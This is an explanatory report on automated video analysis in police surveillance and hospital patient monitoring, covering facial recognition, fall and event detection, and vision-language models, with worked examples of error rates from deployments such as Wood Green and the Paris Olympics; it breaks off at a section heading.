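# Automated video analysis in surveillance and patient monitoring: how it detects and recognises people, how often it errs, and what the errors cost

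## What video analysis systems do and how their errors are counted

Automated video analysis uses software to extract information from camera footage without a person watching all of it. London's Metropolitan Police put temporary cameras in Trafalgar Square in the 1960s, according to a Home Office paper, *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), and for decades afterwards a camera's usefulness depended on the person watching the screen. Software now does much of that work. Police use it to find wanted people in a crowd, and hospitals use it to detect that a patient has fallen or to estimate a pulse from across the room.

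Police forces and hospitals buy different products, but most work the same way. The software computes a number from the picture and compares it with a limit. If the number passes the limit, a member of staff has to decide what to do. The possible errors are also the same, so the same terms can describe them on a high street and in a psychiatric ward.

### Four questions about a video

A video analysis system may perform any of four tasks: detecting whether someone is present, recognising what they are doing, identifying who they are, and measuring bodily functions such as heart rate. Each task needs its own technique, and a correct result on one is not evidence of a correct result on another.

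On 18 March 2026, the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition on the High Road in Wood Green, north London. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of stored pictures of people the police want to find. If a man on the watchlist walked past the camera and a woman collapsed a few metres behind him, the system would raise an alert only for the man, because the woman's face resembles no stored face and the system does not detect falls. A fall detector on the same camera would raise an alert only for the woman, without identifying her.

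The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, similarly separates technologies that match faces from "inferential" ones, which look for a person who has collapsed or who keeps pacing at a known suicide spot. It puts the recognition of objects such as hats, bags and vehicles in a third group. In one of its examples, police search hundreds of hours of high-street footage for a jacket of a particular colour and style to work out the route of someone wanted for a violent offence, without matching a face. The software finds only similar jackets, so somebody has to check the inference that the same person wore them all.

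A video system in a hospital room usually doesn't need to identify the patient, since the staff know whose room it is. East London NHS Foundation Trust has a camera system called Oxevision in its seclusion rooms, where psychiatric staff isolate patients who are often acutely unwell. Staff there use it for spot checks of pulse and breathing, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), a paper from the public inquiry into deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex. Williamson (2026), in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*, reports that the camera is infrared and films round the clock. If a patient were lying motionless on the floor of such a room, software could report that someone is there, that the person is on the floor, and that the person is breathing fourteen times a minute or not breathing. Software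 that reported only that someone is there would give the same output in an emergency as on a quiet night.

All of these tasks start with finding the person in the video. Software has to find a face before it can compare that face with others, and skin or a moving chest before it can estimate a pulse or a breathing rate. If it fails to find the person, the later steps fail too.

### From frame to response

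The processing of a single video frame is easiest to follow in police street surveillance, because the police have published the terms they use. Most of the terms used here come from the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for forces in England and Wales.

The camera at Wood Green films a stretch of pavement, but the software can use only the part where faces are sharp, large and well lit enough. The College calls this part the zone of recognition. The software finds the faces in the zone, up to a maximum per frame that the operator can set, and converts each one into a template, a list of numbers that represents its features. A template works only with the algorithm that made it, so a force that changes its software has to make new templates from the original pictures.

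The software then compares the passer-by's template with that of every person on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. A score above the threshold produces an alert. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives the force's usual threshold as 0.64 and its minimum as 0.6. These scores are on the software's own scale, so 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. If no score passes the threshold, the system immediately deletes the passer-by's image.

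After an alert, an officer compares the two pictures, allowing for factors such as glare, rain or a lowered head, and decides whether to approach the person. The College calls this adjudication. It counts an alert as "confirmed", whether true or false, only after officers have approached the person and found out who they are. Before then, a "true" alert is one that an officer judged true from the pictures.

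The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) logs every such operation, including the one at Wood Green. An estimated 31,360 faces passed the camera there in five and a quarter hours, and the software compared them with a watchlist of 17,338. It raised 22 alerts. Officers confirmed 19 as true, judged one more to be true without confirming it, and confirmed two as false. By the College's definition, a confirmed false alert means that officers had already approached someone who was not the person on the list. They made ten arrests. Eleven alerts led to no action, and at most two of those were false, so at least nine were correct.

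The process in a hospital room has the same steps, but staff may start it themselves. In a spot check, a nurse requests a reading. With an activity alert, the software alerts the nurse, much as street surveillance software alerts its operator. When North East London NHS Foundation Trust tried Oxevision in a seclusion suite in 2021, its safety assessment listed ways the process could fail: the software might display the wrong data, someone might tamper with the sensor, or the user might not act on a risk posed by the patient's location or activity. The trust rated all of these risks as acceptable. No test of the software would reveal the last failure, because the software would have worked correctly. The trust's instructions described the system as a "safety net" between the observations staff already had to make, so the people responding to it would be the same people whose rounds it was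 meant to back up.

### Verification and identification

Face recognition covers two tasks, verification and identification, which differ considerably in difficulty. In verification, the software compares a face with one stored face to decide whether both belong to the same person. Phones do this when their owners unlock them, and so do passport gates. In identification, the software compares a face with many stored faces to find who it might be. NIST, the US standards institute, which tests face recognition algorithms, calls these tasks one-to-one and one-to-many matching.

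Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, with one chance of a wrong match. At Wood Green, comparing 31,360 faces with 17,338 stored ones made about 544 million pairings, nearly all of them between two strangers. An algorithm that confused strangers once in a million pairings would work very well for unlocking a phone, but at Wood Green it would have produced over 500 false matches.

The consequences of an error also depend on the task. Patrick Grother of NIST points out that when a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner tries again. If a database search returns the wrong person, that person may come under further scrutiny, usually without knowing it.

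Police use facial recognition in three ways. Live facial recognition either produces an alert or doesn't while the person is still in the street. Retrospective facial recognition is done later, starting from a still image of an unknown person, which police call the probe image. It may come from a shop's camera or a witness's phone. The search returns stored pictures that resemble the probe image, and a trained operator looks through them for a match. In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer on the street uses a mobile app to compare a person's face with custody photographs, without having to take the person to a police station.

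### Counting right and wrong answers

A system that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two. In an invented example, a care home tests a fall detector on 1,000 video clips, 100 of which show a fall. An alert for a real fall is a true positive, and an alert for anything else is a false positive. A fall with no alert is a false negative, or miss, and a clip with no fall and no alert is a true negative. The software scores each clip between 0 and 1, and the home tries two thresholds for an alert.

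| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (fall, alert) | 95 | 80 |
| False negatives (fall, no alert) | 5 | 20 |
| False positives (no fall, alert) | 90 | 9 |
| True negatives (no fall, no alert) | 810 | 891 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 1% |
| Precision | 51% | 90% |

The three percentages are shares of different totals. Sensitivity is the share of real falls that set off an alert, which at the lower threshold is 95 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of clips without a fall that set off an alert, 90 out of 900. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, 95 out of 185. Precision matters to the nurse who responds to an alert, while sensitivity matters to the patient who has fallen. Of the three, only precision depends on the base rate, which is how common falls are among the clips.

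Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 81 false alarms but adds 15 missed falls. Some trade-off is unavoidable because the scores of clips with and without falls overlap. A resident who drops heavily into an armchair may score higher than one who slides slowly off the edge of a bed, and no threshold can then classify both correctly. Better software shrinks the overlap and can reduce both kinds of error, whereas changing the threshold reduces one and increases the other. The College of Policing tells forces to set their thresholds to get as many true alerts as possible while keeping the false alert rate "to an acceptable level". Testing the software cannot establish what level is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

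A pulse reading fits the table only once somebody sets a limit, such as an alert above 120 beats a minute, so that each reading counts as a positive or a negative. Without a limit, the error is the difference between the reading and the true pulse. If the camera gives 80 beats a minute and the true figure is 72, the reading is off by eight, which may or may not matter.

Police use other names for the same quantities. Their true recognition rate is sensitivity. If ten people on the watchlist walk past and the system raises a correct alert for nine, the rate is 90%. Their false alert rate is nearly the same as the false positive rate, but they divide by everyone who passes, not only those who are off the list. The College's example is one false alert for every 1,000 people, or 0.1%. At Wood Green, that rate would have meant about 31 false alerts. There were two, a rate of 0.006%. Precision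 was 20 out of 22, or 91%, if the unconfirmed alert was correct. The system was therefore wrong about six times for every 100,000 people who passed, and in one of every eleven alerts.

That account omits sensitivity, which cannot be calculated from the log. When someone on the watchlist walks past without triggering an alert, the system deletes the image and nobody learns of the miss. To measure misses, a police force has to put its own officers on what the College calls a Blue Watchlist, send them through the crowd and count how many the system catches. On a ward, missed falls do come to light, because the next member of staff to open the door will find the patient on the floor, though perhaps too late to help.

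### Who uses these systems

At least ten police forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition by December 2025. The Metropolitan Police's log for 6 January to 16 October 2026 lists 295 deployments, which scanned about 4.6 million faces and produced about 2,900 alerts, 17 of them confirmed as false. The force usually carries the cameras and computers in a van, but it also tried fixed cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026 (Metropolitan Police, *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 on scanning more than 500,000 faces. That trial had a very low false alert rate, with only one false match, but it led directly to no arrests.

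Retrospective searches are routine. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the national search software reports around 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million police custody photographs. Operator-initiated searches are newer. Two forces were using them in December 2025, and by November 2026 the Metropolitan Police was testing them with 100 officers, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group that campaigns against such uses. Outside the police, shops use face matching to spot suspected thieves, and nightclubs use it to spot people they have barred. The Home Office mentions both uses but gives no figures for either.

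The most common arrangement in general hospitals is probably the "virtual sitter", a member of staff at a remote desk who watches several patients at risk of falling and can speak to them or send a nurse. Software may help by flagging a patient who starts to climb out of bed. Some care homes use fall detectors of the kind in the table above. Psychiatric wards use what the health service calls vision-based monitoring. *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), a review for England's care regulator, the CQC, found systems that track location and activity, systems that measure vital signs, and both automatic and human monitoring of the footage.

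Evidence from the Lampard Inquiry suggests that Oxevision is the dominant brand in England. Trusts differ widely in where they use it. Oxford Health has it in 25 of its 26 mental health wards, while East London has it only in the seclusion areas of 13 wards. North East London installed it in bedrooms on successive wards up to 2024, then removed it from most of them after reviewing it in 2025 and finding too little evidence that it worked as intended.

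## Detecting people, postures and events

A fall alert depends on several estimates. The software has to find the people in each frame and follow them from one frame to the next, and may also need to estimate their posture. It then tests whether the result fits a description such as "fall", "patient alone" or "intrusion".

### Boxes, tracks and skeletons

A detector is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a label such as "person" or "bed" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers train the network on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn the correct boxes by hand. The network usually produces several overlapping boxes for the same person, so a clean-up step keeps the one with the highest score and deletes any that overlap it heavily. This step can also delete the only box around a second person, for example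 when a nurse leans over a patient and their boxes overlap too much.

To test a detector, researchers compare its boxes with hand-drawn ones on new pictures. The boxes never match exactly, so researchers need a rule for how close is close enough. They usually measure intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the hand-drawn box around a seated patient is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels further right. The boxes share 16,000 pixels and cover 24,000, which gives a score of 0.67. Many tests accept anything above 0.5. If the detector's box were 40 pixels off, the score would be 0.43 and such a test would count both a false positive and a miss, although a nurse looking at the screen would hardly notice the difference.

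True negatives have no sensible count here, because a picture contains endless places where nobody is. Researchers therefore leave out the false positive rate and report precision and sensitivity, which they usually call recall. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

F1 combines precision and sensitivity into a score from 0 to 1 that stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with a precision of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.26 has an F1 of 0.41, whereas the ordinary average of the two figures is 0.62.

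A detector processes each frame separately, and a tracker links its boxes over time. A common type of tracker uses each person's recent movement to predict their next box position, then pairs the predictions with the new boxes so that they overlap as much as possible. Some trackers also compare clothing or build. If a person disappears behind a pillar, the tracker keeps their track open briefly in case they reappear. When two people cross paths, the tracker may swap their labels. A swap does not affect a head count, but it can make a rule such as "the same person has stood here for ten minutes" give the wrong result. A label such as "person 7" lasts only as long as the track and does not reveal who the person is.

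A box drawn around a person gives little information about posture, since someone crouching and someone lying curled up on the floor can fill the same rectangle. Pose estimation adds a skeleton by locating the joints and drawing lines between them to show the position of the trunk and limbs. For each joint, a network computes how likely it is to be at each point in the picture and picks the most likely one. The line from hips to shoulders is nearly vertical when a person is standing and nearly horizontal when they are lying across the camera's view. Bedclothes hide the hips and knees, which makes their estimated positions less reliable. A flat picture also loses depth, so a person lying with their feet towards the camera can produce an upright skeleton.

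### From positions to events

Developers can write rules that detect events from people's positions. A fall rule might require the hips to drop by half the person's height within a second and the trunk to stay horizontal for the next ten. An intrusion rule might require the bottom edge of a person's box to lie inside an area an operator has drawn on the picture. Staff can understand and adjust such rules. But a patient who slides slowly off the bed doesn't meet the speed condition, so the fall rule will miss the fall.

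The alternative is to train a classifier on clips that people have labelled "fall" or "no fall". It can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down, such as the way people grab at furniture. It also depends heavily on its examples, many of which are staged because footage of real falls is scarce. When a classifier makes a mistake, its developers often can't say which part of the clip caused it.

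### "Patient alone" in eleven hospitals

*Continuous Patient Monitoring with AI* (Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule-based system that the Californian company LookDeep Health runs in eleven hospitals in one US network. Most of the monitored patients are at high risk of falling. The camera stands on a mobile cart, switches to near-infrared in the dark and analyses one frame a second on its own processor.

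In each frame, a detector finds people, beds and chairs, and labels each person as patient, staff or other. A separate calculation compares successive frames to estimate the amount of movement in the whole scene, on the bed or in a "safety zone" drawn by the remote observer. Rules then combine these results. The system reports "patient alone" when it counts fewer than two people on average and at least one is a patient. It reports "supervised by staff" when it counts two or more and at least one is staff. A five-second filter smooths the output, so missing a nurse in one frame doesn't change it.

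Under these rules, if the detector misses the nurse, the system reports a supervised patient as alone. If it mistakes a coat on a chair for a visitor, it reports that a patient who is alone has company. If it misses a patient in an otherwise empty room, it can't report "patient alone" at all. One frame a second is enough to tell whether somebody is in the room, but a fall may be over within one or two frames. The study gives accuracy figures for finding people, identifying their roles and judging whether the patient is alone, but not for detecting falls.

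The company tested its detector on 10,000 frames that it had kept out of training. It also tested YOLOv4, a widely used detector, without further training. YOLOv4 scored an F1 of 0.41 for "person" with a precision of 0.98, which implies a sensitivity of about 26%. It rarely mistook anything else for a person, but it missed about three people in four. It had been trained on everyday photographs, which probably include few people lying under blankets and filmed in infrared from a cart in the corner. Further training on 700 hospital frames raised the F1 to 0.85. With about 34,000 frames it reached 0.91, with a sensitivity of about 86%. A detector's score on everyday photographs is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a ward, but training it further on a fairly small set of local pictures can make up most of the difference.

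For "patient alone", the F1 on the same frames rose from 0.28 to 0.92. Gabriel and colleagues also checked this output over time. Reviewers watched blurred video summaries of ten patients, covering a total of 54 patient-days, and logged when each patient was alone. The software's accuracy against these logs was 0.82 ± 0.15, slightly higher by day (0.84) than at night (0.80).

Much of the gap between 0.92 and 0.82 may come from the age of the software. The logs date from 2023, when the detector in use had an F1 of 0.85 for "person". The version with that score reached 0.86 for "patient alone" on the frame test. The patients also differed, since the frames came from many rooms and the logs covered only ten people, all of whom had fallen. With so few patients, one badly placed camera can lower the average, and for one of the ten the software greatly overestimated the time spent alone at night.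 The two figures are also different measures, since accuracy counts true negatives and F1 does not.

If 0.82 is read as plain agreement, the software was wrong for about eleven minutes in every hour. This may understate the error. The researchers calculated the figure with logistic regression, a statistical model that here predicts the logged state from the software's output. Such a model can score well by always predicting the more common state. For a patient who is alone 80% of the time, it could score 0.80 even if the software's output were useless. The study also reports an error of only one to two minutes an hour for two related measures, "alone and moving" and "supervised by staff", but that figure compares hourly averages, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out.

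All six authors are current or former employees of LookDeep Health, and a hospital system that uses the product paid for the research. The company has published the software's outputs for more than 300 patients but not the video, so outsiders can't check the outputs against what happened in the room.

### Event detection at the Paris Olympics

The largest public test of event detection took place in France. A law of May 2023 let police and transport operators use software to look for eight kinds of event in security camera footage from sporting, recreational and cultural gatherings. The software could not identify anyone. The national railway, SNCF, had a use for it because it had some 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them.

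The official evaluation committee, the Comité d'évaluation, published its findings in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The Paris police, SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP used software from Wintics, and the city of Cannes used a product from Videtics. Each kept its own count of correct and false alerts.

| Event | User and period | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
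|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,222 | 324 | 79% |
| Person in a forbidden area | SNCF, six events | 660 | 233 | 74% |
| Crowd too dense | RATP, Olympics | 305 | 41 | 88% |
| Crowd too dense | Paris police, Paralympics | 359 | 42 | 90% |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 100% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 42 | 151 | 22% |
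| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 206 | 423 | 33% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 4 | 3 | 57% |

The software performed best at detecting events that depend only on where people are, but perspective still caused errors. When the head and chest of someone standing on a platform appeared to be over the track in the flat image, the system reported an intrusion. At Vaires-sur-Marne, where the rowing took place, moving branches, animals and insects set off false intrusion alerts.

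Abandoned objects are harder to detect because whether a bag is abandoned depends on where its owner is. The software could raise an alert if nobody stood beside a bag for a minute. It couldn't tell one person from another, so a stranger who stopped next to an abandoned bag could prevent an alert, and an owner standing just outside the picture could trigger one. It also mistook benches, puddles and people sitting still, including homeless people, for luggage. During the Olympics, SNCF counted 270 alerts for abandoned objects. Of these, 168 were false, 81 were for cleaning equipment, and SNCF's staff considered the other 21 relevant.

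The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes between correct alerts and useful ones. An alert for a cleaner's bucket is technically correct, since the bucket is an unattended object, but useless to the person who has to check it. Intrusion alerts triggered by maintenance workers on the tracks had the same problem. RATP's staff passed only 14 of their 1,569 correct Olympic alerts to the security control room.

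Detection of people lying on the ground after a fall was very poor. The Paris police tested this function while setting up the system and found that it confused a person with any object of similar size, so they didn't use it during the Games. In Cannes, the software mistook the pavement for a fallen person. Fire detection was little better, and flashing beacons, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset triggered alerts. We can infer little from these results about fall detectors in bedrooms, where the camera is close and the furniture is known. On a street, the software also has to distinguish people who have fallen from people who have chosen to sit or lie down.

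During the Cannes film festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in thirteen days, or about two a minute, day and night, for the one municipal police officer on each shift. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. Results improved at later events in Cannes, after the city chose lower-mounted cameras, raised the alert thresholds and worked more closely with the supplier. The software did not learn during the trial, so the improvement came mainly from better setup by people.

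The users also chose some settings to keep false alerts down. RATP set the speed for a "crowd movement" so high that it had no such alerts during the Olympics, and SNCF's perfect precision for crowd density rests on five alerts. Sensitivity remains largely unknown. Measuring it would have required watching all the footage and noting what the software missed, and the users rarely checked even a sample. SNCF checked its incident reports and found no relevant event on the cameras and dates concerned. The Paris police made no such check until the committee asked about Vaires-sur-Marne, where the software had spotted two police patrols in a forbidden area. They then found that no other patrols had been there that day. The committee had also wanted staff to stage events, for example by leaving a bag or stepping into a closed area, which would have been an easy way to count misses.

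Very few alerts led to action that would not have happened anyway. The committee counted one such intervention by the Paris police and four by SNCF during the Olympics and Paralympics. It attributed the low number partly to the huge number of officers already on the spot, and found the software more useful in places that nobody was patrolling. The police were more positive and rated 55 of their 431 detections during the Paralympics as operationally useful.

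A report for the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, found the results too limited to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it. Parliament has nevertheless extended it repeatedly. The Constitutional Council struck down one extension in April 2025 because it had nothing to do with the transport bill that contained it, according to a submission to the council by La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology. In a later law, parliament prolonged the experiment to 2027, giving the 2030 Winter Olympics as the reason. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that a security law passed in the summer of 2026 prolongs it again, to 2030, and widens it. Police may now use the software around buildings and public places that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, for three months at a time, renewable for as long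 as the threat lasts. Longer use at one site would at least leave time for the calibration that the Comité d'évaluation considered crucial, and would make it harder to excuse not measuring how often the software misses events.

### Detecting weapons

A weapon detector on a security camera is an object detector trained on pictures of guns and knives. It can find only weapons that are in view, so it cannot replace a metal detector. The main difficulty is that weapons look small in the picture. If a person 1.7 metres tall takes up 200 pixels of the picture's height, a 20-centimetre handgun takes up about 24 pixels, and the hand covers part of it. A phone or an umbrella handle can look much the same at that size. To reduce false alerts, developers can require the weapon to appear in several consecutive frames, or have a person check the picture before anyone calls the police. Both precautions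 take time, but without them a false alert can send armed officers to someone who is holding nothing dangerous.

Only Cannes tested weapon detection in the French trial. Wintics had decided against offering it because its software wasn't good enough, and the interior ministry had not required suppliers to provide it. At the film festival, the Videtics software raised many false alerts for movements such as stretching out an arm or scratching a nose, which suggests that it relied partly on posture. It also missed some police officers' guns, especially those held close to the body.

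With lower cameras and better settings at the Christmas market, the software detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol, but it still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons. Only one alert in the whole Cannes trial sent officers to the scene, where they found a blunt imitation katana that someone had won at a funfair. The alert was arguably correct, since the object looked like a weapon. The trial produced no figure for sensitivity, although it would have been easy to measure because armed police and soldiers walked past the cameras every day.

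### Asking questions about video

All the systems described so far detect a fixed list of things. A hospital that wanted an alert for patients pulling at a drip would need somebody to collect and label examples, then train a new model. Vision-language models remove that step. They cut sampled frames into small patches and convert each patch into the same kind of numbers that a language model uses for words. A nurse could then type a question such as "Is the patient pulling at the drip?", and the model would process it together with the pictures and produce a written answer.

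A written answer comes with no similarity or confidence score, so there is nothing obvious to set a threshold on. To get scores, Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, had a vision-language model describe each clip in a sentence or two. A second model then scored how strongly the description implied each label on a list, such as "fighting" or "normal", and the clip was given the label with the highest score. An operator can add a new kind of event just by adding its name to the list. But the second model works only from the description, so it can't take a punch into account if the description leaves it out.

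The researchers tested four small, freely available models on RWF-2000, a collection of real-world clips that show either a fight or ordinary activity. Their accuracy figure is the average of the scores for the two kinds of clip, so readers can calculate sensitivity from the other figures.

| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | Implied sensitivity | False positive rate with faces blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
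| Gemma-3 | 86% | 20.5% | 93% | 31% |
| NVILA | 83% | 14% | 79% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 82% | 24.5% | 89% | 33.5% |
| VideoLLaMA-3 | 83% | 8.5% | 75% | 10.5% |

The models' accuracies are within four percentage points of each other, but the models would perform very differently in a control room. VideoLLaMA-3 missed a quarter of the fights, while Gemma-3 missed only 7% but reported a fight in one out of five peaceful clips. Even at the lowest false positive rate, a camera that sent one peaceful clip a minute for analysis would produce about 120 false alerts a day.

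Blurring faces to protect privacy lowered the accuracy of all four models and raised their false positive rates, even though faces matter little in recognising a fight. Replacing whole bodies with computer-generated ones lowered accuracy more in three of the four, by up to 11 points, partly because the generated bodies changed from frame to frame. LookDeep's detector, by contrast, scored slightly better on blurred images than on clear ones, having been trained on blurred faces. A system needs to be trained on the same kind of images it will run on, or at least tested to see how any difference affects it.

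Benschop and colleagues also used UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos covering 13 kinds of crime and other unusual events, along with normal footage. Giving the models a few worked examples in the prompt improved accuracy on average but tended to raise the false positive rate. The researchers split long videos into segments and scored them leniently, counting a video as correct if the right label ranked first in any one segment, even if the model mislabelled the rest. They ran each test only once. They concluded that the models showed promise for simple tasks such as spotting fights but were not reliable enough to run complex surveillance on their own.

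That conclusion applies to models with at most eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. Much stronger models have appeared since, but a hospital or police force that doesn't want to send its footage to an outside company may still choose a small one. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) sets out a standard procedure for testing such models, using the same clips, settings and four prompt styles for each. Without it, one model may outscore another only because its prompt was better worded. The procedure also includes timing each answer, which matters when someone has to respond urgently.

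Results on clips of street fights and burglaries are weak evidence of how well a model will work in a care home. A resident's fall may be slow and half hidden by a bed, and a model that looks at only a few frames can miss it. Before relying on such a model, a care home would need to test it on labelled footage from its own rooms. Investigators also need to test models on their own footage, but they usually lack labels. *VESSI* (2026), which describes a vision-language tool for investigators, therefore scores models partly on how often they report something and how those reports are spread over time. Such a score can expose a model that raises an alert on every clip or on none, but it can't establish whether any particular alert is correct.

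## Recognising who a person is

Software recognises a person by comparing a new picture with a stored one, so it needs a feature that looks much the same in both. The face is the most useful one that an ordinary camera can record. If the face is hidden, turned away or too distant, software can use clothing, build and walk instead, but these distinguish people less well.

### Turning a face into numbers

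Once a detector has found a face, the software locates a few landmarks on it, such as the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates, resizes and crops the picture so that the landmarks fall in roughly the same places in every picture. This alignment corrects for a tilted head, but it cannot recover the far side of a face that the camera recorded only in profile.

A neural network converts the aligned face into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The police call an embedding a template when it is stored for searching. No single number in the list corresponds to a feature such as the width of the nose, and the list is useful only because of how developers train the network.

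One training method uses three pictures at a time, two of the same person and one of somebody else. If the two matching embeddings are not closer to each other than to the third by a set margin, the training program adjusts the network slightly to bring the pair closer together and move the third away. Another common method trains the network to identify everyone in the training set, then discards the part that outputs the identities. With either method, after millions of pictures, embeddings of one person lie close together and those of different people lie far apart, even for people who were not in the training set. A police force can therefore add a face to a watchlist without retraining the network.

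The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, each with *n* numbers, it is

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, if embeddings had only three numbers, the lists (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1) would both have length 3. The products of their matching numbers add up to 8, so their similarity is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. Comparing the first list with (1, −2, 2), which also has length 3, gives 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44.

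Many developers convert the result to their own scales, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). The right threshold often differs even between versions of the same product.

### Searching with and without a threshold

Suppose the police search a database of three people for a man recorded by a shop camera, and the scores are 0.82 for Adam, 0.37 for Brian and 0.21 for Carl. The man is Adam, so the search has ranked the right person first. If the police had never photographed Adam, the same search would have ranked Brian first with 0.37. A search without a threshold always returns someone, even when the right person is not in the database. With a threshold of 0.6, it would have returned Adam in the first case and nobody in the second.

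Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, calls a search without a threshold "investigation", because a person reviews the candidates, and one with a threshold "lights out", because the decision is automatic. Searching without a threshold helps investigators because a poor picture can lower the right person's score below any useful threshold and still leave that person at the top of the list. NIST (2019) found that in at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones.

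Two rates describe how well a search works. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return somebody else. If a tester runs 1,000 searches of each kind, and the software returns the right person in 950 of the first kind and somebody else in three of the second, the TPIR is 95% and the FPIR is 0.3%. NIST usually reports the miss rate, which is 100% minus the TPIR.

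Raising the match threshold tends to lower both the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and the false positive identification rate (FPIR). Without a threshold, the FPIR is 100%. A figure such as "99.9% accurate" for a search without a threshold is a TPIR, so it applies only to people who are in the database.

### Why a larger database produces more false matches

Let *p* be the chance that a comparison between two strangers scores above the threshold. The chance that it correctly scores below is 1 − *p*. If a search compares an absent person with *N* stored faces, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that all of them come out correctly is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one false match is what remains:

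FPIR = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When *Np* is much smaller than 1, (1 − *p*)ᴺ is very close to 1 − *Np*, so the FPIR is about *Np*. Doubling the database then doubles the rate of false matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test for the British police, uses this rule to convert results for a watchlist of 180,000 pictures into figures for shorter watchlists.

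The table takes *p* to be one in a million.

| Faces in the database | FPIR by the full formula | Np |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 17,338 (the Wood Green watchlist) | 1.7% | 0.017 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 19 million (the British custody database) | over 99.99% | 19 |

For large databases, *Np* is no longer a good estimate of the FPIR, which cannot exceed 100%, but it still gives the average number of false matches per search. At this error rate, a search of the British custody database for someone who isn't in it would return 19 false matches on average. Software for large databases therefore needs a far lower error rate. The two confirmed false alerts at Wood Green, out of some 544 million pairings, suggest a rate of about one in 270 million at the threshold the police used.

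The formula assumes that all comparisons are equally likely to go wrong and that errors are independent. In practice errors cluster, partly because every comparison in a search uses the same probe image. Suppose that *p* still averages one in a million but that all the errors fall on a tenth of the people searched for, perhaps because their pictures are blurred. For them *p* is one in 100,000. In a database of a million faces, nearly every search for one of them produces a false match, and no search for anyone else does. The FPIR is then 10% instead of 63%, but the false matches are all in searches for the same people, and the next search for any of them will probably produce another.

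The assumption also fails for relatives. A man whose brother is on the watchlist is much more likely to be falsely matched than the average *p* suggests, and images of identical twins may score about as high against each other as two images of the same twin. NIST runs a separate test on telling twins apart.

Having several photographs of the same person also matters, because *N* counts photographs, not people. The National Physical Laboratory filled out its test watchlist with about 180,000 custody photographs of some 116,000 people. A passer-by who resembles one photograph of a person probably resembles that person's other photographs too, so the extra photographs add fewer false matches than the formula predicts. They also give the software more chances to recognise the person when they walk past.

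A person is more likely to be falsely matched if the watchlist includes many people similar to him. Suppose a young man walks past a camera, and 3,000 of the 18,000 people on the watchlist are young men of his ethnicity. If the chance of a false match is one in 100,000 with each of them and one in 10 million with each of the others, his overall chance of a false match is about 3,000 ÷ 100,000 + 15,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or just over 3%. Nearly all of that comes from the 3,000 similar men. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that differences in error rates between groups grow when the same group is common both in the database and among the people searched for. It also points out that some algorithms do not search by making a separate comparison with each entry in the database. The formula does not apply to these algorithms, so testers have to measure their false positives directly.

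### NIST's results on photographs

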